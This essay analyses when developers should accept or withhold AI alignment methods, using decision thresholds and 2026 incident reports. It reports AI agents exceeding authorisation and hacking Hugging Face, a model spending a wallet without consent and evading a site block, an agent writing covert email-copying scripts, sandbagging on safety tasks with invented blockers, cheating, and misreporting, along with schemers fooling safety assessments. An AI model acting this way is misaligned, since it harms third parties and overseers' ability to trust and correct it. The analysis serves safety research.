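# The costs of withholding a sound AI alignment method

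## What does it mean to reject a sound alignment method?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. An alignment method is a technique, or a set of techniques, for doing so. Many alignment methods are forms of extra training. For example, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. One published remedy is to train the model on its own answers in which it did not do this.

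A method is sound if it would work on the systems it is proposed for, whether or not anyone can yet show this. Success on current models does not settle whether a method is sound. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. Developers therefore have to judge methods before they know whether they are sound, and they can make two kinds of error: relying on an unsound method (a false acceptance), or refusing or delaying the use of a sound one (a false rejection).

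Judging alignment methods has become harder to keep up with, because AI systems now propose them too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with tools for running experiments and a forum for sharing results, tried to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stood in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of work on existing techniques. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

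*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a second experiment, on ten familiar alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents worked on one failure at a time. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The runs produced 1,601 methods. A researcher who spent one working day on each would need more than six years. Rerunning them all by hand was impractical, so Chen and colleagues had the agents describe every method in a short paper before training, while a separate AI monitor checked the code for rule-breaking.

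The pace may rise further. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the research group METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI help. Outsiders cannot check the figure because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. But a speedup is consistent with *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded from the first experiment that the scarce resource in alignment research is shifting from ideas, and the labour to try them, to good ways of evaluating the results.

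### The four outcomes

A method is either sound or not, and a developer either accepts it or withholds it. That gives four cases.

| | Developer accepts the method | Developer withholds the method |
|---|---|---|
| **Method is sound** | The system does what its developers intend, and they have it early. | False rejection: a working method lies idle, and the developer waits or uses something else. |
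| **Method is unsound** | False acceptance: the developer trusts a system that may not do what it should. | The developer avoids a mistake, at the price of the review, and still needs a method. |

Most writers on the subject worry about the contrast in the bottom row. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways a research programme can fail. In the first, nobody finds a method that works, and everyone knows it. In the second, the research looks convincing but contains an error nobody has noticed, so the developer confidently deploys a misaligned system. A developer who withholds an unsound method is in the first position, which is uncomfortable but still allows them to act.

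In the top row the loss is harder to picture, because its size depends on what the developer does instead.

### Forms of withholding

Withholding covers more than saying no. Outright refusal is the plainest form: the developer decides against the method and stops working on it.

Probably more often, the developer asks for another round of review. The weak-teacher experiment shows why this can be reasonable. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that their trial was at fault, since it used only one crude way of reading out the model's preferences. Rejecting the method for good on that evidence would have risked a false rejection, and adopting it would have been rash. Further testing was sensible, but if the method was sound, testing also delayed its use.

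A developer can also accept a method for weaker systems only. This is appealing because mistakes there do less harm and the results are easier to judge. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones used to develop them. That is encouraging, but the gap between a small open model and a company's most capable system is much larger. If the method would also have worked on the most capable systems, the restriction withholds it where it matters most.

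Finally, a developer can use a method without publishing it, which for everyone else has much the same effect as rejecting the method. Anthropic released the software behind the ten-failure experiment so that others could align their own models with it. But it explained the redactions in METR's report by saying that the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. A developer could have the same reason to withhold an alignment method that also made its models more useful.

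### A system that waits and a system that ships anyway

What a false rejection costs depends above all on whether the next system waits for the method.

When an AI system's release depends on a trusted alignment method, withholding a sound method delays the system's benefits. Suppose a company has a medical AI system that would prevent 20,000 deaths a year (an invented figure), but will not release it without an alignment method it trusts. The company has a sound candidate, which reviewers hold for nine months before they agree that it is sound. The delay makes the system no safer, and 15,000 people die whose deaths it would have prevented.

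Suppose the launch date is fixed, because a rival is close behind or because management has promised it. The company estimates its launch risk, the probability that deploying a very capable system at a given time ends in catastrophe, at 8% with its current method and 5% with the new one. Both estimates are right, but the reviewers still reject the new method. The system launches on the same day it would have otherwise, with a chance of catastrophe three percentage points higher than it had to be.

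A company can also face both the delay and the extra three points if the reviewers take nine months without reaching a verdict and the company then launches with its old method.

Which case applies depends on how companies behave, and the recent evidence is mixed. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, recounts how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. But she says OpenAI then released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe. She attributes the release to competition, since each week of restraint gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers.

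Withholding a sound alignment method reduces safety only if the fallback is worse, which is not always the case. In a further test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 devise alignment training for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a simulated audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's ordinary alignment training, reached 72%. If Anthropic had rejected the automated method and used its ordinary training, the model would have done no worse on this measure. Anthropic might have spent more time or money, since the automated method needed only about 2,400 training examples.

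### Why some alignment research is hard to check

Developers would rarely reject a sound method if they could simply test whether it was sound. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith considers whether AI systems could safely do alignment research at the level of the best human experts. He focuses on how far developers can test whether a method is sound, and he sorts research by how it can be judged.

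Carlsmith calls the easiest kind of work to judge "number go up". It has a clear metric, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks, and a reviewer only has to check whether the metric improved. The next easiest is what he calls normal science. Reviewers have to make vaguer judgments, such as whether an experiment was well designed or whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they can use experiments to expose wrong ideas and use mathematics and logic to check proofs formally. People have a good record of judging this kind of work, and Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research belongs here. Alignment research also has advantages over biology and physics, since researchers can look inside an AI model, alter it at will and repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer.

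The remaining kind is conceptual research, which a reviewer can evaluate only by thinking about the argument and discussing it with others. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, all fields where disagreements last. In alignment, the category includes accounts of how an AI system might become dangerous, overall strategies, and safety cases (structured arguments that a given system is safe enough to deploy). Work belongs in this category if there is no test for it when someone has to judge it. Carlsmith excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual advance, because it made predictions that others could check.

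Most alignment methods fall on both sides of this line. The agents in the ten-failure experiment produced number-go-up results, but somebody first had to decide that those benchmarks were the right ones. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups benchmark design with conceptual work, and calls it often the hardest part of empirical research. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) lists problems that are hard to score, and one of them is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. That is nearly the same as asking whether the technique is sound. A method can therefore pass every experiment and still depend on an argument that reviewers have to judge without a score.

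A method is also harder to judge when its author is an AI system. Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process behind it. People assess a physics textbook both by working through the physics and by looking at who wrote and reviewed it. The second kind of evidence is plentiful for a trusted colleague but limited for an AI system, because the system may have learned to produce what its evaluators like. Evaluators would therefore reasonably give a correct argument less credit if it came from an AI system than if it came from the colleague.

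This is why reviewers are most likely to reject a sound method when they have only weak ways to check it. Suppose there are 100 sound methods and 100 unsound ones, and reviewers accept a method only if they are at least 90% sure it is sound. (This acceptance threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do.) If 95 of the sound methods and 5 of the unsound ones pass an experimental test, a method that passes is 95% likely to be sound. The reviewers accept the methods that pass and wrongly reject only 5 sound ones. Now suppose the reviewers can only read an argument for each method, and they find the arguments for 60 sound methods and 40 unsound ones convincing. A method with a convincing argument is then only 60% likely to be sound, and the other methods are even less likely to be. The reviewers therefore reject all 100 sound methods, even though their reasoning is correct.

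If the developer lowers the bar to 50%, it accepts the 60 sound methods and the 40 unsound ones together. Weak checking makes both errors more likely, and the bar determines which one the developer makes. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI-generated research than with human research, because training on human approval leaves the mistakes that humans tend to miss, and reviewers facing a large volume of work may hurry. They also observe that whole fields of science have refused to adopt well-supported ideas, although the example they develop, 19th-century physicists' belief in a light-carrying aether, is a case of accepting a false idea.

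Carlsmith argues against refusing AI help with alignment. If AI systems speed up the building of more powerful AI while safety work depends on people, who are slow and few, he expects those people to run out of time. He sees four ways in which things might still go well: the alignment problem turns out to be easy, powerful AI is a long way off, governments and companies agree on a long global pause, or AI helps to create digital emulations of human brains, which could then do the research quickly. He thinks it unwise to count on any of them. He also thinks refusing automation would make it harder to improve how people check alignment research, because automated experiments could test ways of helping them judge arguments that they cannot yet judge alone. These are reasons not to refuse all AI-generated methods, but they are much weaker reasons to accept any particular one. Carlsmith also wants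 developers to slow down enough to leave time for safety work.

### Why many writers fear false acceptance more

When a flawed idea spoils an attempt to make AI more capable, the training run fails and the company tries again. Carlsmith points out that there may be no second try if the safety case for a very powerful system is flawed. Bowkis and colleagues make this their central argument. Other sciences correct their errors through repeated trials, but alignment lacks a safe way to do that because the trial that exposes an error could be the deployment of a misaligned system.

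The extreme outcome is an AI takeover, after which people could no longer correct anything. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He also thinks that no current remedy for models that cheat and deceive is reliable yet. Someone who shares that view will want strong evidence before relying on a new method, even if that means rejecting a fair number of sound ones.

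The argument is strongest for very capable systems that developers would hold back if they rejected the method. A company that adopts a poor remedy for sycophancy in a small chatbot can retrain the chatbot next month. And if a powerful system will ship regardless, rejecting a sound method does not eliminate the risk of the uncorrectable outcome. In the fixed-launch-date example, the company that rejected the method still faced an 8% risk of that outcome, compared with 5% if it had accepted.

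## How sure must one be before accepting beats waiting?

The reviewers in the earlier example accepted a method only if they were at least 90% sure it was sound. A developer can calculate the right threshold from the losses that would result from accepting an unsound method and from withholding a sound one.

Let A be the loss from a false acceptance and R the loss from a false rejection, both in the same unit, such as lives or percentage points of launch risk. A correct decision counts as no loss. If the method has a probability p of being sound, a developer who accepts it loses A with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × A. A developer who rejects it has an expected loss of p × R. Accepting has the lower expected loss when

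p > A/(A + R)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. If a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the developer should accept only when more than 99% sure. The reviewers' bar of 90% would be right if A were nine times R. The threshold falls as withholding a sound method does more harm. With A fixed at 99, the threshold is 99% when R is 1, 90% when R is 11 and 75% when R is 33.

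Pauker and Kassirer derived the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with R and H with A gives the formula above.

The threshold can move a long way when only R changes. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a South African study in which clinicians decided whether to treat hypothetical patients with HIV for tuberculosis. For a hospital patient in a stable condition, the clinicians' choices implied a threshold of about 80%. For an unstable patient, who might die if wrongly left untreated, it was 3.4%.

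The same review gives a reason to calculate the threshold instead of picking a number that feels safe. In a small Rwandan study, health workers said they would want to be 52.5% sure of tuberculosis before treating it. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%, or 11.9% after adding cost and regret. As one explanation, de Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians mind a death they cause more than one they fail to prevent. A developer may feel the same way about a catastrophe of its own making, and can include that in A. But regret accounted for only a small part of the gap in Rwanda, so a threshold set by feel can be much higher than the person's own values support.

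### When the system would ship anyway

A and R both measure the difference between accepting and rejecting the method, so they depend on the developer's fallback. In the earlier example, a company estimated its launch risk at 8% with its current method and 5% with a new one, if the new one was sound. Suppose the risk would be 10% if the new method was unsound. With a fixed launch date, a false rejection adds three percentage points to the risk and a false acceptance adds two. The threshold for accepting is therefore 2/(2 + 3), or 40%.

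Now suppose that rejecting the method means shelving the system, and that the company values the system's benefits as much as a six-point cut in launch risk. If the method is sound, launching carries a five-point risk, so a false rejection forgoes a net gain of one point. If the method is unsound, the risk is ten points, so a false acceptance results in a net loss of four. The company must now be at least 80% sure that the method is sound before accepting it. A company that is only 60% sure should use the method if it will launch anyway, but should not launch if it would otherwise shelve the system.

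The lower threshold is easy to abuse. It assumes that an unsound method adds only two points of risk, which is plausible if the company keeps all its other safeguards. If the company trusts the new method enough to drop some of them, an unsound method might raise the launch risk to 20%. A false acceptance would then add twelve points of risk, and the threshold would be back at 80% even with the launch date fixed. The company also has to be honest about whether the date is fixed. If its own managers could move the date, they could still delay or shelve the system, and they should compare using the method with those options.

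### What one more test is worth

Developers can often test a method again before deciding. Another test is worth its cost only if some result would change the decision.

Suppose a method has a 90% probability of being sound, the loss from accepting an unsound method (A) is 100, and the loss from rejecting a sound one (R) is 10. Accepting is better only if the probability of soundness is above A/(A + R), which here is 100/110, or 90.9%. At 90%, accepting the method has an expected loss of 10 and rejecting it has an expected loss of 9, so without more evidence the developer should reject it.

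Suppose 95% of sound methods and 30% of unsound ones pass a test. Out of 1,000 methods like this one, 900 are sound, so 855 sound methods and 30 unsound ones pass. A method that passes is therefore 96.6% likely to be sound, and the developer should accept it. The other 45 sound methods and 70 unsound ones fail, so the developer should reject a method that fails, since it is only 39% likely to be sound. The 30 false acceptances contribute 3 to the expected loss per method, and the 45 false rejections contribute 0.45. The total is 3.45, compared with 9 without the test, so the test reduces the expected loss by 5.55. If each month of delay adds 1 to the loss, the developer should be willing to wait up to about five and a half months for the result.

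The value depends heavily on how many unsound methods pass. In this table, 95% of sound methods pass in every row.

| Unsound methods that pass | Probability of soundness after a pass | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 0.95 | 8.05 |
| 30% | 96.6% | 3.45 | 5.55 |
| 60% | 93.4% | 6.45 | 2.55 |
| 80% | 91.4% | 8.45 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 90.0% | 9.00 | 0 |

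In the last row, unsound methods pass as often as sound ones, so the developer learns nothing by waiting and rejects the method whatever the result. The test is already worthless once 85.5% of unsound methods pass, because a pass then no longer raises the probability that the method is sound above the threshold for accepting it.

Even a good test can be useless if the developer is already sure enough either way. de Rooij and colleagues give formulas for the range of starting probabilities that the method is sound in which a test can change the decision. For the test that 30% of unsound methods pass, the range runs from about 76% to 99.3%. A developer below that range would reject the method even if it passed, and a developer above it would accept the method even if it failed.

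Higher stakes make weak tests less useful. If A is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for accepting a method rises to 99%. A method that passes the same test has a 96.6% chance of being sound, so the developer rejects it whether it passes or fails, and the test is worth nothing. A test that only 1% of unsound methods pass would be worth 7.55.

### How AI-produced safety assessments could mislead

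In practice, nobody knows how many unsound alignment methods would pass a given review. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the number could be high when AI systems do the research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to align the next. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, even though they assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming.

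The argument begins with fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success. Some are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people judge them badly in systematic ways. Alignment research has many of the second sort, because researchers cannot safely observe what they most want to know, which is whether a powerful system would do serious harm if given the chance. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer about the real system.

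OpenAI describes the same limitation in *How we measure alignment*. It cannot put a model in every situation the model might meet, so it also relies on proxies. One of its studies found that models prone to second-guessing tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. But the models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use. This suggests that such proxies are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a given model will misbehave, and a safety assessment needs that estimate.

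Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors on these tasks to be harder to find than human ones, partly because training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could fix that in seconds but might never think to look. Later, agents may rely on concepts that people cannot understand. They may also design the measures of alignment, and a flaw in one measure would then affect all the research that optimises for it.

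The evidence for this part of the argument is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will pass off bad work as good, but they only cover cases that researchers caught, and the worry is about cases they would miss.

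A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is competent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new agent is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being a schemer, and each paper would wrongly clear a schemer 30% of the time but would always clear an honest agent. If the papers' errors are independent and all ten clear the agent, the chance that it is a schemer falls below one in a million. Now suppose the shared theory has a 5% chance of being false, in which case all ten papers would clear any agent. The chance that the agent is a schemer is then about 1 in 180, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change that.

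Correlations like this can arise because the agents share weights and training data, because human reviewers share biases, or because researchers across the field use the same methods. They can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do so fails at once. A developer could simplify the correlations by asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's selection.

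Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents that do these tasks reliably, and neither is ready. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to judge and hope that the skill carries over, but they could check this only if they were able to judge the harder task. Or they could use scalable oversight, which often means breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the easier judgements would still be fuzzy, and existing schemes have no good way to combine correlated probabilities.

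The argument applies less to methods with a clear measure of success. Chen and colleagues chose their ten alignment failures partly because benchmarks fixed in advance could be used to measure whether a method worked. For all ten, the top method beat the untrained model on tests hidden from the agents. Carlsmith similarly holds that people are fairly good at judging ordinary empirical science. But whether the results would hold on a much more capable system is still a fuzzy judgement.

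### Why more of the same review may add little

If Bowkis and colleagues are right, a convincing method is less likely to be sound than it looks. Suppose that training on approval raises the share of unsound methods that pass a review from 30% to 80%. In the table, the probability that a passing method is sound then drops from 96.6% to 91.4%, just above the threshold. If the stakes were slightly higher, the developer should reject the method.

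Repeated attempts can have the same effect without any training on approval. If each variant of an unsound idea has a 30% chance of passing and an agent can submit ten independent variants, the chance that at least one passes is 97%. Chen and colleagues took precautions against this, but they warn that their agents' best score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. They also excluded 2.4% of runs for cheating, including some in which the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

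A reviewer who knows all this can trust AI-written research less, but will then reject more sound methods as well.

The argument also makes further review less valuable. In the worked example, a second test with the same pass rates would be worth about 1.67 if its errors were independent of the first one's. If the same reviewers read the same argument again and miss the same flaw, the second round adds delay but no protection, even though it may seem careful to a developer who doubts the first review.

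An experiment on AI reviewers shows how much the kind of review matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting information that a reader would need. The best single system caught 71. Running the same model three times turned up no further errors, but pooling the findings of all the systems raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and reporting every measure, and none of the systems noted their absence.

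Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also affect the value of a review. If unsound methods went undetected at the same rate as the planted errors, the best single system would pass 29% of them and the pooled review 7%. If both also passed 95% of sound methods, the pooled review would be worth 7.85 in the worked example and the single system about 5.65. But a larger group of reviewers also raises more mistaken objections. If the pooled review passed only 60% of sound methods, it would be worth 4.7, less than the single system.

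Another limitation of planted errors is that they measure only how well reviewers find the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. Bowkis and colleagues are mostly concerned with errors nobody anticipated. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity* also warns that human reviewers may lose their skill as AI systems take over more of the checking. A review could then become less reliable even if its budget and procedures stay the same.

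So a developer with doubts about a method should look for a test that could reveal a new kind of failure. For example, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that in the experiment where AI agents trained a strong model with a weak teacher, the agents' best method scored 0.94 when Anthropic tried it on mathematics, but only 0.47 on computer code. Further trials on mathematics would not have revealed the weakness in code. If no such test is available, the developer should decide on the evidence it has. That will often mean rejecting the method, since a lack of good tests does not make it more likely to be sound.

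### What if the loss is extinction?

All these calculations treat A as finite, but some people would object that no benefit could make up for human extinction. As A grows without limit, the required confidence, A/(A + R), approaches 100%. No evidence about a real AI system will ever justify complete certainty, so no method would seem to meet the requirement.

This conclusion does not follow if rejecting the method also leaves a risk of extinction. In the example with the fixed launch date, a false acceptance adds two percentage points to the risk and a false rejection adds three. If the catastrophe is extinction and the loss from it is X, then A is 0.02X and R is 0.03X. X cancels out, so the threshold is 40% however large X is. If X is infinite, both choices have an infinite expected loss and can be compared only by their probabilities of extinction. That probability is lower with the new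 method whenever the method is more than 40% likely to be sound.

The objection is stronger when the developer could avoid the risk by shelving the system. In that case X does not cancel, because the benefits lost by shelving it do not grow with X. If X is large enough, those benefits no longer justify even the 5% risk that remains with a sound method. The usual reply is that people make some finite trade-off whenever they deploy anything. OpenAI says it cannot test alignment exhaustively, so whenever it releases a powerful model it accepts whatever risk its tests have missed. Someone who thought extinction infinitely bad would have to refuse a one-in-a-trillion chance of it even in exchange for a cure for every cancer. Most people would not go that far. They might instead accept a method only if the chance that it is unsound is below one in a million, but this is also a finite trade-off,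 and it implies A is about a million times R.

Doctors make such trade-offs with lives on both sides. The tuberculosis calculations include deaths from the drugs as well as from the disease, and still give thresholds of a few per cent. However, a doctor treats many patients, so good and bad luck tend to even out, whereas nobody could learn from an extinction or make up for it later. Expected utility theory applies even to a choice made only once, but it assumes that any loss, however terrible, is worth risking for a real gain if its probability is small enough. The objector can reject this assumption without contradiction, but must then refuse the cancer cure.

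The reply also shows only that A is finite, not that it is small. Developers accept some risk of catastrophe, but they may be accepting far too much. Someone who puts A at 9,999 times R needs to be 99.99% sure of a method, and no reviewer can reliably tell 99.99% from 99.9%. The estimate of R matters a great deal here, because if withholding the method costs ten times as much as the developer thought, the highest acceptable chance that the method is unsound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

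## What harm continues while a sound method is held back?

Developers already release models with alignment failures they know about. In November 2026, OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

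In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI researchers noticed a problem with the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On safety work, it added needless steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported blockers that did not exist. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when they presented a task as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities work. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. The researchers had no evidence that it was underperforming strategically.

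If a developer withholds a sound remedy for failures like these, users keep getting incomplete reports and safety researchers worse help. Worse help slows safety research, including the search for better alignment methods, which can prolong the failures.

Such failures clearly count as harm from withholding the method, because network security can't stop a model from leaving something out of a report. The 2026 cases in which AI agents entered other people's computer systems are harder to classify, because ordinary safeguards also failed.

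### Which of the 2026 incidents would better alignment have prevented?

This section counts incidents in which a model did something that its developer did not intend and that a soundly aligned model in the same position would not have done. It excludes cases where the model did what it was asked but people had set up the task badly.

The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that faults in the test had made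 impossible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to failures in both alignment and safeguards. The agents cheated, rarely gave up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced complex cheating, which became more frequent during the run. OpenAI had not given the tests the protections that its public products have, and it was not running its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on them. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

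California, which sued OpenAI in November, stresses the second set of causes. The attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Both accounts can be right, because either fix might have been enough. Some agents found the message board, recognised that the others were attacking a real company and refused to join in. If all the agents had reliably done the same, they would not have attacked Hugging Face, however weak the barriers were. A sound alignment method could therefore have prevented this harm.

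How much harm continues while a method is withheld depends on what else the developer fixes. OpenAI later found that the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make its models more than 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Suppose 100 test runs would end in a break-in without those protections, and a new alignment method would halve that number. On its own, the method would prevent 50 break-ins. If the protections had already cut the number to one, the method would prevent half a break-in on average. Withholding the method therefore does much less harm when the developer has good protections, at least until a model finds a way around them.

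Some smaller incidents are easier to classify. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four from June 2026 that OpenAI disclosed in October. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it without the owner's consent to buy something it needed for its task. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site had blocked its first request. Both models went ahead even though their written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was permitted or ethical. Better containment could have limited the damage, but the fault was in the models' decision to proceed.

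In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). If testers tell a model to attack a practice target and their setup directs it to a real one, the model is largely doing what they asked. A very careful model might notice the mistake and stop, but the main fault is in the configuration, so these breaches do not count as harm from withholding a sound alignment method.

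Incidents in India fall between the two. The Indian Express's *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that agents from both companies reached the systems of Indian firms during research and testing. India's computer emergency agency found that the models had exceeded the authorisation for their tasks, which suggests an alignment failure. But one firm had stored passwords in plain text. An official called the damage relatively limited because the AI companies noticed and reported the activity. None of the affected firms had noticed it.

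The public record is too thin to classify many other cases. OpenAI has also admitted the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had made public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The security company Manifold compiled 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of them. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according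 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Without those investigations, any total is a guess. Manifold's 59 incidents average about four a month. If misalignment caused half of them, and a sound method would prevent half of those, withholding the method for six months would allow about six preventable incidents. Both fractions are made up, and the count includes only incidents that became public.

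### Did anyone have a remedy to withhold?

Harm from misalignment can be blamed on withholding a sound method only if one existed. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thezvi argued that better safeguards would not be enough, that developers had to fix the training process, and that nobody knew how. If that is right, the Hugging Face attack is an example of the harm that occurs when no sound method exists, and no reviewer was to blame for rejecting one.

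OpenAI's response makes it less clear whether holding back a sound method caused harm. Besides pausing some of its training, the company said it had accelerated existing alignment work, including rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. If any of that training was sound and ready before July, leaving it out was a harmful delay, but if it was still a research idea, OpenAI had nothing to withhold.

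Alignment training can also create new failures while reducing the one it targets. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). A developer who counts the incidents a method would prevent should therefore subtract those it would cause.

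### What automated researchers can already offer

The ten-failure experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a real stock of AI-produced methods awaiting a decision. One of the ten failures was reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured instead of doing what the user wants. OpenAI named reward hacking as a primary driver of the Hugging Face attack.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed on each. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a low score to a method that does badly on any one benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks scores only 32%, although the ordinary average is 55%. This made it harder to succeed by a narrow trick. When the agents worked on only one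 benchmark, their gains did not generalise. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because they could try again after every score, while the humans could not revise their ideas. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

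The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Teams of 12 agents also spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together. A company could therefore soon have many plausible remedies for everyday failures, with human approval as the slowest step.

The harm from a slow approval could add up even if each case was small. Imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a week and, in one of every 1,000, makes a false claim that the user acts on. A sound method would halve that rate, but the company spends 26 weeks reviewing it first. During the review, users act on false claims in 2.6 million conversations, and the method would have prevented 1.3 million of these cases. Most would do little damage. But the company could withdraw the method if it went wrong, so accepting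 a bad method would also do little damage, and the company would need only modest evidence to accept one.

It is unclear whether the same methods could have stopped the Hugging Face attack. Most of them came from short training runs on small models, whereas the attack came from agents that had worked for days. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may appear only during such long tasks, where each experiment is slow and expensive. They also did not test whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI saw cheating increase during this kind of training.

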